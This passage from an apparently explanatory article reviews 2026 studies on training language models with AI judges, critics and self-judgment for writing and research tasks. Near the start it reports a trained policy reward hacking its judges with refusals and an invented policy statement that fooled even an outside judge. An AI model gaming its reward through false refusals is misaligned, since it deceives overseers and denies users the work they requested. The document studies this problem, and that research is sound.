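| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned without gpt-oss-120b's examples | 86.0 | Reward hacking lowered them |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |

The judges that led to high scores had all learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. They may have learned its mistakes as well as its skill, so a policy that learned to fool the small judge would also fool the large one. If so, a judge kept out of training is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the judge used in training. Using a model from another series doesn't guarantee that, because the trick also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

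The outside standard in this experiment was gpt-oss-120b, but people were needed to discover that it had failed. This didn't require difficult judgments of taste, because anyone who asks for an essay can see that a refusal isn't one. An opposing critic might also have caught the failure, since the made-up policy is a false statement about the request, much like the invented approvals that disappeared when DeepMind added a critic in mathematics. Opposition may therefore be valuable on subjective tasks because many ways to cheat on them involve matters of fact. Liu and colleagues recommend adversarial training for judges but didn't try it.

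### Critics that help with writing

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained a critic that cooperates with the writer, called the actor, on creative writing and research reports. The actor produces a draft, the critic comments on it, and the actor revises. The critic gets a high reward if its comment identifies a real weakness and the actor follows the advice and improves that part of the text. The actor then learns to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts.

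The researchers reward all this together because a good comment can be useless to a particular actor. In their tests, larger critics wrote comments that scored higher when judged alone, but the same actor's revisions hardly improved. A critic trained alongside one actor learns what that actor can use. If a small model is replying to a grieving user, "show more empathy" may be correct but too vague for it to act on, while it can follow "move the survival rates to the end."

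Revision helped most when it followed a comment on the actual draft. On WritingBench, a writing test scored out of 100, the first drafts of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 72.3. Revising without a comment added 1.0 point, revising after a comment meant for a different draft added 0.6, and revising after the trained critic's comment on the right draft added 2.8. After the actor had learned from such revisions, its first drafts averaged 76.0, and three rounds of alternating training for critic and actor raised this to 76.7.

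During training, gpt-oss-120b was again the outside standard and calculated every reward. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 of the revisions, four for each of 200 prompts. Opus chose the same best revision as gpt-oss-120b for 89.5% of prompts, and the two agreed on 77.9% of the pairs that neither had scored as equal. This is reassuring about small differences in how the two judges score, but it can't rule out a weakness they share.

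The human check is better evidence that the writing had improved. Three university students compared responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the actor trained with the new critic on 42 prompts and the original model on three. They also preferred the version from alternating training to the one from a single stage, by 36 prompts to five. The students would have noticed if anything like the fake refusals had spread through these responses.

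The students didn't provide the reward, so they served as auditors, much as DeepMind proposes. Three readers and 50 writing prompts are enough to show a large improvement in general quality. They provide little evidence about cases where readers would disagree for good reasons, and a majority vote hides that disagreement.

### A model that judged its own research

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, went further in removing outside scores from training. They gave a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters open-ended research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. The model designed a team of its own copies, specifying what each should do and pass on. After the team finished, the model compared the result with its best earlier one and redesigned the team. It later ran the best design for each task 18 times, ranked the results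 itself, and trained on the top 15. The researchers repeated the whole cycle once with the improved model.

The model alone decided which finished report was better, and no stronger judge chose the training examples. The copies earned no reward for refuting each other. They did run code on real data, so a program that crashed gave them some outside information.

Lee and colleagues measured the gains by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compare the trained model's work with the original model's on three tasks kept out of training. Excluding ties, the trained model won 53.9% of the judgments after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The success rate rose from about 29% to 32% on ScienceAgentBench, a public benchmark of programming for scientific research. It fell from 37.3% to 35.2% on Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of work at a computer's command line, but that change is about as large as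 the variation between runs.

The model's judgment also appeared to improve. Its agreement with the two outside models rose from 73% to 93%, though it had trained only on examples of doing the tasks. This somewhat supports the idea that a model already contains much of the standard and can learn to apply it better. It also shows that training on self-chosen examples doesn't always lead to collapse, at least over two cycles. Much of what the model learned was how to divide up work. Without being told to, it passed work to a copy of itself in one of 110 runs before training and in 87 afterwards.

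Yet the 93% measures agreement with GPT-5.5 and Claude, and no person judged the reports. GPT-5.5 also wrote the research tasks, so it helped determine both what the system worked on and what counted as good work. That may be acceptable for a backtest of a trading strategy, where quality depends largely on whether the code runs and the figures are right. If the same procedure were applied to replies for grieving users, it could move a model toward replies that GPT-5.5 and Claude rate as kind. Finding out whether those replies were kind would require asking people who had lost someone.
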